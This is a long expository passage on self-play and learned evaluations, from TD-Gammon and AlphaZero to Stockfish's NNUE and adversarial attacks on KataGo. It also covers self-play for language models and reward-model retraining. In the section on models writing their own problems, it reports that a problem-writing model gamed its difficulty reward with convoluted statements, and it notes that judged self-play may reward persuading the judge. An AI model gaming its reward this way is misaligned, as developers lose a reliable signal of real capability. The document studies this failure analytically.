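Tesauro used this method to train a neural network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon. The network chose the moves for both sides. It started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. A version that received only the positions of the pieces, with no hand-written features, played 200,000 games and became about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

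Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-written features, and the new network became much stronger than any earlier backgammon program. Its results against some of the world's best players improved with more training and a deeper search:

| Version | Games | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 51 | 13 points behind |
| 2.0 | 38 | 7 points behind |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 point behind |

These samples are small for a game with so much luck, and the opponents weren't the same each time. But TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by leaving a piece exposed to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon instead moved one of its rearmost pieces. This choice was supported by rollouts, in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. The program might have been making the same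 mistakes in all these games, but tournament players tried the new move and did well with it, and the old one nearly disappeared.

According to Tesauro, dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into a wide variety of positions and helping ensure that even random play would eventually end in a win or loss. They also made the true chance of winning change gradually between positions, which made it easier for a network to learn than in chess, where one small change can turn a win into a loss. Without dice, he warned, a program might develop a horrible strategy that gives consistent results in self-play because both sides keep to the same narrow set of positions.

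### KnightCap

Researchers had trouble repeating TD-Gammon's success in chess. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, combined temporal-difference learning with deep search. Like the Chinese chess program in section 5, their method, TDLeaf, learns from the positions at the end of the best lines that the search finds. It compares the scores of successive end positions and corrects them:

$$d_t = J(x^{l}_{t+1}, w) - J(x^{l}_t, w)$$

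$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \nabla J(x^{l}_t, w) \sum_{j=t}^{N-1} \lambda^{j-t} d_j$$

$J$ is the evaluation, squeezed between −1 and 1, and $x^{l}_t$ is the end of the best line from the position at move $t$. For the last comparison, the result of the game replaces the later score.

KnightCap started with sensible values for the pieces and zero for all its other weights. Baxter and colleagues let it play people and other programs on an internet chess server. Over three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master. They repeated the experiment twice with similar results.

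KnightCap's developers also tried to keep it from learning to expect opponents' blunders. When its score rose after an opponent's move it hadn't predicted, they set the difference to zero. This goes further than Samuel's repair, which only weakened the update.

Baxter and colleagues then trained another copy by self-play, starting from the same weights. After 600 games of self-play, it scored 11% in 100 games against the version trained on the server. That is a gap of about 360 rating points, so self-play had probably still helped a little. They explain that a program with no randomness plays many nearly identical games against itself. Outside opponents forced KnightCap into positions it misjudged. Players on the server also tend to choose opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap's opponents got better as it did.

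The starting piece values also mattered. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap began with a rating of about 1250 and had gained only 300 points after more than 1,000 games on the server. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) report in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* that updating from the positions in the game gained 200 points in 300 games, compared with 500 for TDLeaf, which updates from the ends of the best lines.

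The experiment doesn't show that self-play fails in chess, because KnightCap played only 600 games against itself, while TD-Gammon had played hundreds of thousands, and nobody had added randomness to replace backgammon's dice. Around the same time, Beal and Martin Smith did add some random moves to self-play. Within about 2,000 games, their program learned piece values at least as good as the traditional ones, though it had nothing else to learn.

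### AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero made self-play work in chess on a much larger scale. It started with random weights and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns an estimate of the result, $v$, and a probability for each legal move, $p$. During training, it ran 800 simulated lines of play before each move, mostly following moves that the network considered promising. How often the search tried each move gave an improved set of probabilities, $\pi$. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

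$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

AlphaZero's games have no dice, so its developers added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and had the program choose its moves partly at random. They also ended very long games as draws, so that every game gave a result to learn from. Their previous program, AlphaGo Zero, had required a new network to win 55% of its games against the current one before replacing it, much as Samuel had required a majority. They dropped this test for AlphaZero and updated a single network continuously.

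AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors. That is over 70,000 times as many games as KnightCap played. After about four hours, it overtook the version of Stockfish that DeepMind used for comparison. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. Its score of 57% corresponds to an advantage of about 50 rating points. Today's Stockfish is much stronger than either program.

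Self-play can leave a program weak in positions that it rarely reaches against itself, and opponents have exploited such weaknesses to beat very strong Go programs.

### Language models that play games

Developers have adapted self-play for language models, most simply by having a model play actual games. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on text games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A program applied the rules and determined the winner. The models got better at reasoning in general, whereas training against a fixed opponent failed.

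In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write more such games. A programming error could reward the wrong player, so they themselves wrote the code that assigns rewards and didn't let the model change it. The model wrote the rest, including the code that decides who has won. A second model then programmed each game from its written description, without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever gave different results, Li and colleagues discarded the game. This check misses mistakes that both models make. They ended up with 26 new games in addition to the three from *SPIRAL*.

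The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself. Its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9, contributing 2.4 of the 19.4 points gained. Imitating the larger model on reasoning tasks that weren't games had already brought the score to 60.8, so the games themselves made only a modest difference.

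### Models that write their own problems

In another approach, one model writes problems and another solves them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to mathematics, using the proof checker Lean to check each proof. The goal was to solve as many of 3,323 existing problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, the first model wrote an easier related one for practice, and the second made eight attempts to prove it.

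Lean can check a proof but not whether a practice problem is useful. Bailey and colleagues therefore rewarded the problem writer for problems that were hard but solvable. If the solver succeeded in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the reward was $1 - s$, except that it was zero for problems the solver never solved or solved too easily. For example, the reward was 7/8 for a problem solved in one of eight attempts and 1/2 for one solved in four of eight.

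The problem writer learned to exploit this reward. It wrote long, convoluted statements, and eventually over 80% of them had conclusions with parts joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The solver got more problems it could learn from, but they helped it less with the original problems.

To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied its score by the reward for difficulty, so a problem had to do well on both. They had looked at bad problems from a long test run and written instructions telling the Guide to mark them down, much as Berliner had repaired BKG by watching it play. The Guide kept the problems close to the originals in style and length. The projected long-run share of problems solved was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gain of 1.6 points is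 small, since the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems still did worse than the whole method, with a projected solve rate 7% lower. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each. But by then the smaller system had produced about 1,900 outputs per original problem, including those from practice.

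The Guide was a frozen copy of the starting model, so training the other two couldn't change how it judged problems. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems will need a Guide that learns, because different practice problems become useful as the solver improves. But a Guide that learns could drift towards approving bad problems.

### Models that vote on their own answers

When there is no proof checker or answer key, a model can answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest.

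This can help at first because a majority is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority of nine independent answers is then right 73% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and training mostly rewards the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most likely answer pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, even if the answer is wrong.

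In practice, the gains often don't last. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a system called R-Zero for 15 rounds. One model wrote questions, and another learned by treating the answer it gave most often to each question as correct. Its accuracy on separate problems with known answers peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Four common warning signs, including the variety of the model's answers, didn't reveal the decline.

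R-Zero's reward for questions may be part of the problem. If a fraction $p$ of the answers match the majority, a question earns

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. A good question at the right level of difficulty can have this effect, but so can an ambiguous question with no right answer.

Wang and colleagues propose training a small model on one round's questions and answers, measuring how well it predicts the next round's, and stopping once the new material is no harder to predict. In their experiment, the added difficulty fell to zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. This measure can show that the system has stopped producing anything new, but not that its answers are wrong.

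Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting improved only models with extra training in mathematics. Another model improved temporarily on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. This is very close to the problem in Samuel's footnote. A model that answers "0" to every question collects the full reward because its answers always agree, just as a formula that counts squares always has a delta of zero.

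Fixed incorrect labels did less damage. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answers. Models from the Qwen family still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, though other models tolerated fewer wrong labels. Unlike a label chosen by majority vote, a fixed label doesn't change when the model repeats a new answer, even if the label is wrong.

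*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when voting can replace checking, but describes the question as unsettled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys several safeguards, such as detecting when the correct answer is disappearing from the votes. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Learned judges

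Tasks such as creative writing may have no single answer to vote on, so developers use another model as the judge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys self-play research and finds that most of it still deals with tasks that a program can check.

They also tested nine candidate judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Without a rubric, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, so several did worse than guessing. A rubric raised the range to 64% to 84%. The researchers chose these examples because they were misleading, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary ones. But self-play can produce answers that mislead a judge, because those answers earn more reward.

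A rubric may also stop helping once a model trains on it, as the medical answers in section 2 showed. And if two copies of a model compete for the same judge's approval, a stronger opponent may only push both to get better at persuading the judge, not at the task.

### When the definition of winning is wrong

Self-play corrected AlphaZero's estimates because the result of each game didn't depend on those estimates. If AlphaZero scored a position as winning and kept losing from it, training lowered the score.

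Self-play would not have corrected an error in the rules themselves. If AlphaZero's programmers had accidentally counted stalemate as a win for the player who forces it, when it is really a draw, AlphaZero would have learned to force stalemates, and its estimates would have become very accurate predictions of the wrong result. Its opponent would have used the same mistaken rule, so playing more games wouldn't have exposed the error. More learning would have made AlphaZero better at the wrong game, just as it would have made Samuel's program, with the reversed sign, better at give-away checkers.

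In chess, someone could find this error by comparing the program with the rulebook or entering it in an ordinary tournament. Li and colleagues had a written description of each game's rules, so they could use a second model to program the game again. Developers don't have a complete description of what makes an answer helpful or a story good. If they suspect that the judge is wrong, they need evidence from outside the self-play, such as whether people who followed the model's advice solved their problem.

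## Learned evaluations

AlphaZero learned its features as well as its weights, but its network needed specialised processors. In early 2018 almost all of the strongest shogi programs still used a weighted sum, because it is quick to calculate and leaves more time to search deeper. Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, then designed a small neural network that could replace the sum at about the same speed.

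### Nasu's network

The shogi programs' sums used an enormous number of weights to score how three pieces stood relative to each other. But a sum can't express that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another, as Nasu (2018) points out in *EUNN*. Berliner had run into the same problem with fixed weights in backgammon.

Nasu called the design NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Each input is either on or off. In chess, one input might be on when "my king is on e1 and there is a white pawn on e4". The shogi version has 125,388 inputs, which is 81 squares for the king times 1,548 placements of another piece.

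Every input has its own list of 256 numbers. The program adds up the lists of all the inputs that are on, once from each player's point of view, which gives 512 numbers. It clips each to the range 0 to 1, and three much smaller layers turn them into a single score.

The clipping lets the network make one feature depend on another. Let $a$ be 1 if a king has lost its pawn cover and $b$ be 1 if the opponent still has a queen. If part of the network calculates

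$$\min(\max(a + b - 1,\ 0),\ 1)$$

the answer is 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. Multiplied by −150, it makes an exposed king cost a pawn and a half while the queen is on the board and nothing after the queens come off. Berliner had needed a product for this, and had trouble with the huge range of his products. A clipped number can't go above 1.

The network is fast because a move changes very few inputs. If $v(p)$ is the sum of the lists for one player in position $p$, and $W_j$ is the list for input $j$, then after a move to position $q$

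$$v(q) = v(p) - \sum_{j \text{ turned off}} W_j + \sum_{j \text{ turned on}} W_j$$

At the start of a chess game there are 30 pieces besides the kings, so each player has 30 inputs on. Each input has a list of 256 numbers, and adding up all the lists takes about 7,680 additions per player. When White moves a pawn from e2 to e4, one input turns off and another turns on, so updating each player's sum takes 512 additions and subtractions. The program has to recompute a player's sum from scratch only when that player's king moves, because the king's square is part of every input.

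About 32.1 million of the shogi network's weights are in these lists, and about 17,000 are in the other layers, which the program recalculates for every position. Nasu chose the sizes so that the program could search as many positions per second as before.

### From Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 19

Shogi programmers had borrowed many ideas from Stockfish and given almost nothing back, according to YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE*. In 2020 one of them, Hisayori Noda, adapted NNUE for Stockfish. Stockfish's developers then tested the NNUE network against the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 fast games. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or a gain of 93 rating points. In 40,000 games with more computing time, the gain was 89 points.

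*Chess AI* (2021) reports that the network was about half as fast as the old evaluation, so Stockfish gained this much while searching fewer positions. Stockfish 12, released a month later, used the network by default. Doggers puts the total improvement over version 11 at about 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

At first the developers kept the old evaluation for positions where one side was far ahead in material, because it was faster and such positions are usually easy to judge. They also hoped to get ideas for new network inputs from the old code. That didn't happen, and after five releases they deleted the old evaluation, which made up roughly a quarter of the program (Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation). By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF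 wiki exploration*.

Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without hand-written evaluation, and it used a second, smaller network for easy positions. The developers dropped the small network in Stockfish 19, the current release, because it had misjudged some of those positions.

Hand-chosen features have meanwhile come back as inputs. *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) describes more than half a year of work on adding an input for each case of one piece attacking or defending another. In one set of 73,728 longer games, these inputs gained about 14 points. In April 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (anematode, 2026) added inputs for pawns that block each other. Programmers again choose the features, as Shannon did, but training determines how much each one counts and in which combinations.

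Stockfish 19 uses the sixteenth version of the network design, with further inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero.

### What the network learns to predict

Stockfish's first network learned to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation gave after a search of moderate depth. *Chess AI* describes this as a multiplier of search depth. For example, a search may find that a fork wins a piece. If a network learns to include that gain in its score for the position with the fork, the next search can start where the old one stopped. Developers can then use the new network's searches to train another one.

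Samuel's Alpha learned in much the same way from its own backed-up scores. His warning about useless formulas also applies here, because matching search scores doesn't require any of them to be right. Programmers therefore often mix in the results of games. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, describes a setting in Stockfish's training program, $\lambda$, that controls the mixture. The target for a position is

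$$t = \lambda\,\sigma(s) + (1 - \lambda)\,R$$

where $s$ is the search score, and $\sigma$ and $R$ are a curve and a game result like those in Österlund's method. Most chess programmers then minimise the squared difference between $t$ and the network's own expected result, according to the forum thread *TL;DR*.

Suppose the search gives a certain kind of position +300, or three pawns, but all such positions are really draws. With Österlund's curve, +300 is an expected result of 0.876:

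| λ | Target if White won | Target if drawn | Target if White lost | Score the network learns if every game is drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.876 | +300 |
| 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 | +214 |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.688 | 0.438 | +121 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the network copies the whole error, and training on a billion more positions labelled the same way won't help. Errors that raise the labels as often as they lower them do much less harm, because they tend to average out.

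Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves only the game results as labels, and these are noisy, as they were for Österlund. In the thread *Leela data publicly available for use*, a developer suspected that results made worse labels when the games contained random moves, which programmers add for variety. Recorded results can also be wrong. When Stockfish's current training program was new, a contributor found a bug in the recorded results, and a developer wrote in *Pytorch NNUE training* that this made every run with $\lambda$ below 1 suspect.

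In practice, developers have often started with search scores and added game results later. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, trained a new Stockfish network with $\lambda = 1$ on one set of positions and then with $\lambda = 0.8$ on another. The engine Triumviratus 5.0, announced in *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), was trained on Stockfish's scores with $\lambda$ lowered from 1 to 0.75, and then on Leela's self-play games with $\lambda = 0.74$.

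Stockfish's training program also has a filter that sometimes skips positions whose score disagrees with the result of the game. Sobczyk found this useful for some data, presumably because many of these games contain a late blunder. But for the positions in the table, the draws are the only evidence that +300 is wrong, and the filter discards some of them.

### What learning fixed and what it cost

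NNUE largely solves the problem of fixed weights. Texel had to give a queen on b7 the same penalty whether or not it had just taken a poisoned pawn. A network can learn a penalty that depends on the other pieces, even if its designers never considered poisoned pawns.

A network can play much better than the evaluation that labelled its training data, even when that evaluation is crude. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) trained a small Chinese chess network in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, using labels from an evaluation that only looked up how good each square was for each piece. The network played about 100 rating points better than that evaluation and no longer fell into some basic opening traps.

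A learned evaluation still depends on which positions are in its training data. Tan and Watkinson Medina warn that a program trained only on balanced positions will give up two rooks for nothing and evaluate the material as level. They recommend that one side be clearly ahead in at least 40% of the positions.

Networks also have trouble with positions in the middle of an exchange, as Shannon's formula did. Stockfish's training program skips positions where the best move is a capture, because training on them makes the network worse. Sobczyk called this "not an ideal solution". Unsettled positions had helped Texel, but Texel ran a quiescence search before comparing a position with its label. An NNUE network has to learn the score without any search.

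The main drawback is that nobody can interpret the weights. When Österlund saw −1.28 for a queen on b7, he could guess the cause and propose a new feature. In Nasu's network, the feature "king on e1, pawn on e4" has 256 weights, and the effect of each depends on all the other pieces. If a developer changed one by hand to correct a position, the scores of many other positions with the same king and pawn could change too.

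Training error isn't a reliable guide to playing strength either. *Pytorch NNUE training* reports that Stockfish's best network at the time had a higher training error than its playing strength would suggest. Sobczyk reports that networks trained in the same way from different random starting points differ measurably in strength. Occasionally one is much weaker than the rest but shows no other sign of a problem.

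So the developers rely on matches even more than before. In August 2026 they tried a new training algorithm to save computing time (tony, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*). The new network made Stockfish slower. It failed a test with short thinking times (97,403 wins and 98,082 losses) but passed one with very long thinking times (18,989 wins and 18,641 losses). The developers accepted the network, although they wrote that they didn't know why it was slower or why it did better with more time.

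### Repairing a blind spot

Suppose White has a king, a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on the a-file, and Black's king stands in the corner where the pawn has to promote. The corner is a light square, so the bishop can't drive the king out, and the game is a draw. Shannon's formula scores it +4 for White. Searching 20 plies deeper usually doesn't help, because White is still a bishop and a pawn ahead.

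Chess players call this a fortress, a position in which the side that is ahead can't make progress. Chess has many more complicated fortresses, and they are hard to evaluate correctly because the pieces alone suggest a win. Developers have three ways to deal with them.

Developers can change the training data. If it includes enough fortresses, labelled as draws because the games ended that way, the network can learn to recognise them. But fortresses are rare in ordinary games, and an engine that misjudges them will label them as wins. Tan and Watkinson Medina dealt with a similar gap by playing every legal move in each recorded position, however bad, and adding the quiet positions that resulted. This also supplies the refuted moves that expert games leave out, but it doesn't correct the engine's wrong labels. Since version 14, Stockfish has been trained on positions scored by Leela, alongside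 or in place of its own, so at least the labels no longer repeat only Stockfish's mistakes.

Developers can add a special case. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to an archived Chessprogramming wiki page, *Stockfish NNUE*, Stockfish shrinks its score towards zero as this limit approaches. If the score shrank evenly, +4 would become +2 halfway to the limit. A line in which White can capture something or safely advance a pawn restarts the count and keeps its full score, so the program prefers it. This method needs no knowledge of fortresses, but it reduces the score only slowly.

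Developers can also correct the network's scores during the search. Stockfish 18 does this with a refined version of a method called correction history. The program records how far the network's scores are from the search results in positions that share a pattern, such as the same arrangement of pawns. If the network repeatedly gives +150 and the search returns +50, the program lowers the network's scores for other positions with that pattern. Samuel's delta measured the same kind of difference, but Stockfish uses it here without changing the network's weights. Stockfish's developers report that this and other changes to the search made version 18 significantly better at judging fortresses, though they give no figures. The correction can work only if at least some lines in the search show that White is making no progress.

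### Retraining a reward model on new answers

Reward models also have blind spots, because training leads a language model to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The usual repair is to collect judgements of the new answers, retrain the reward model on them, and continue training the language model.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, a small language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one in place of human judges, like the gold model in section 4. The researchers used these choices to train a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, and then used that model to train the language model.

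In the first round, the gold score eventually collapsed, becoming negative once the language model had moved about 200 units of KL divergence from its starting point. Picking the best of 1,000 answers moves it by only 5.9, so 200 is very heavy optimisation. By the fourth round, language models that started afresh each round kept a positive gold score at that distance.

But most of the improvement came early, and the gains were small after three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained in the fourth round whatever the researchers did, probably because each new set of answers comes from the current language model, and the next round of training then changes what the model writes. In every round, Wolf and colleagues found that the distributions of the two reward models' scores agreed better at first, then diverged again as training continued.

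Reward models trained on judgements from all rounds did clearly better than ones trained only on the newest judgements. Much of the gain probably came from having more data, since models trained on a mix of old and new judgements did only slightly better than models trained on an equal number of the newest ones.

Retraining the reward model didn't undo damage to the language model. When the researchers started each round from the previous round's language model, its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, though it discarded the earlier rounds' progress. Averaging the old and new language models helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

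These models were small, and the largest reward model had only 160 million parameters. It did better than the smaller ones with nearly every method, so the results may differ for today's systems. I don't think greater size removes the basic problem, because nothing guarantees that the rounds converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change which behaviour scores best.

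### Labels from another model

In this experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and measured the result. If it scored long answers too highly, the small reward model would learn to do the same, and the language model's gold score would go up. The experiment therefore tests whether new data can keep the small reward model close to the gold model, but it can't detect the gold model's own mistakes.

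Developers often use an AI system as the judge in real training too. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two equally good answers one extra point. By the formula in section 1, it picks the longer answer 73% of the time. A reward model trained on its choices learns to add about one point for length. If the developer collects new answers after every round, the reward model will match the judge's choices more and more closely, but it will still add the extra point.

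Mixing in other labels helps in the same way that game results do in chess. If people with no preference for length make 20% of the comparisons, the longer answer wins 68.5% of the time overall, and the reward model learns a bonus of 0.78 instead of 1. This improvement is modest, like the change from +300 to +214 in the table. Adding human comparisons also reduces only biases that people don't share.

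Taking labels from the system's own answers is even riskier. R-Zero, the system in section 7 that voted on its own answers, had fresh questions and labels in every round, but its accuracy began to decline in round 9. Wolf and colleagues' judge at least stayed the same throughout, and it was about 100 times the size of the reward model it trained.

Stockfish's developers also rely on another model's labels, but they can change teachers and play matches to find out whether the new one is better. The choice of teacher can matter even more for language models. The two AI judges in section 2 usually disagreed about which science answer was better. Reward models trained on these two judges would push a language model in nearly opposite directions, and each could agree almost perfectly with the judge it was trained on.

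## Opponents that search for faults

A match tests a program only in the positions that the two sides reach. KnightCap learned more from outside opponents than from self-play, partly because they took it to positions it misjudged. An opponent who deliberately looks for such positions can steer every game towards one and beat a program that is far stronger in ordinary play.

### Blocked positions

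Before chess programs became too strong for people, some players beat or drew against them by avoiding tactics and locking the pawns together. In a blocked position, a plan may take more moves than the program can search ahead, so the program depends on its evaluation. The evaluation still counts a rook as 5 points, even if the rook will never have an open file.

In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) describes drawing such a game against a weakened Fritz 7 after blundering away two rooks for lesser pieces. After analysing a position from this game for 15 minutes, the newer Fritz 9 at full strength still rated White 2.6 pawns ahead, although Mackenzie could find no clear way for White to make progress.

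The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this weakness in 2008 to beat Rybka, the top engine at the time, in an online game with three minutes per side. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely locked, then gave up both rooks for lesser pieces. Neither side could make progress, and the game was heading for a draw under the 50-move rule. Rybka avoided the draw by pushing a pawn to open the position, which Copeland calls a serious error. Nakamura eventually broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops, and checkmated Rybka after 271 moves.

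The evaluation explains why a program would spoil a draw like this. By Shannon's values, giving up a rook for a bishop or knight costs 2 points, so Rybka was 4 points ahead. Suppose the pawn push loses a pawn. The program then compares

$$\max\{0,\ +3\} = +3$$

where 0 is the draw and +3 is the score after the push. While Rybka was shuffling its pieces, the error did little harm, because all the moves shared it. Once the search could see the draw, one option had an exact score from the rules and the others still had inflated ones.

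An opponent who knows how a program scores positions can exploit it. In the fourth game of a 2007 match against the program Zappa, Rybka's operator offered a draw around move 100. Zappa had no winning chances, but its operator declined. Doggers, who was standing next to the board, asked why and reports the answer in *What a way to win*. The operator knew that Rybka scored its position above zero, the value of a draw, so it would sacrifice a pawn to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule. Zappa won the game, and the match by 5½ to 4½.

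In comments quoted in ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match*, Rybka's team later wrote that they had to do more to avoid blocked positions. They found that Rybka 3 handled these positions much better, especially with a high contempt setting, which makes a program score a draw as slightly bad. This makes the program more likely to keep the position open. But if the position is already blocked, contempt makes the program even more likely to spoil the draw.

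Copeland remembers strong players finding these methods by trial and error, while the engine repeated the same strategic mistakes from game to game. A computer can also use trial and error, and it can play far more games.

### An adversary for KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. By 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human.

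Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. Their method was much like KataGo's own self-play training, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but had no access to the weights.

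The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo program, so it first played an early version without search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the adversary was ahead then under the computer rules that KataGo had learned. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

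They trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of its own groups, and then captured the ring. For most of the game KataGo's predicted chance of winning was over 99%, and it often dropped only one move before the capture.

More search helped, but not much. The table gives results against the original KataGo, without the passing rule. A visit is one simulated line of play.

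| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

People can repeat the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have used the method against several other Go programs, so the fault isn't specific to KataGo.

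The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single rating per player can't represent this cycle. On the Elo scale, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an advantage of about 620 points, which would make it seem far stronger than KataGo.

### Why ordinary games missed the fault

People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a 2023 comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*. The network may have learned to count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, a method that could count the same liberties more than once when the stones form a ring. Wu estimated that a simple rule like this would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network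 to replace it with a more complicated correct one. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

Matches are a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a fault decides one ordinary game in 100,000. A match of 10,000 games has only about a 10% chance of including such a game. Repairing the fault would raise the program's score by 0.001 percentage points, or about 0.007 rating points, while Stockfish's short tests are designed to detect gains of about 2 points. But if an opponent can reach the faulty position in every game, the same fault will decide every game.

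### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

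In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more thorough repair would withstand attack. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained for longer and on more of these special positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary.

Their third defence was a different type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. Wu had suspected that this contributed to the fault. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

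New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversaries | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversaries | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
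| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one stone back, but Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

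The defences had some effect. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But the attacks also took little computing. The adversary with the 81% win rate had used less than 5% as much as the program it beat.

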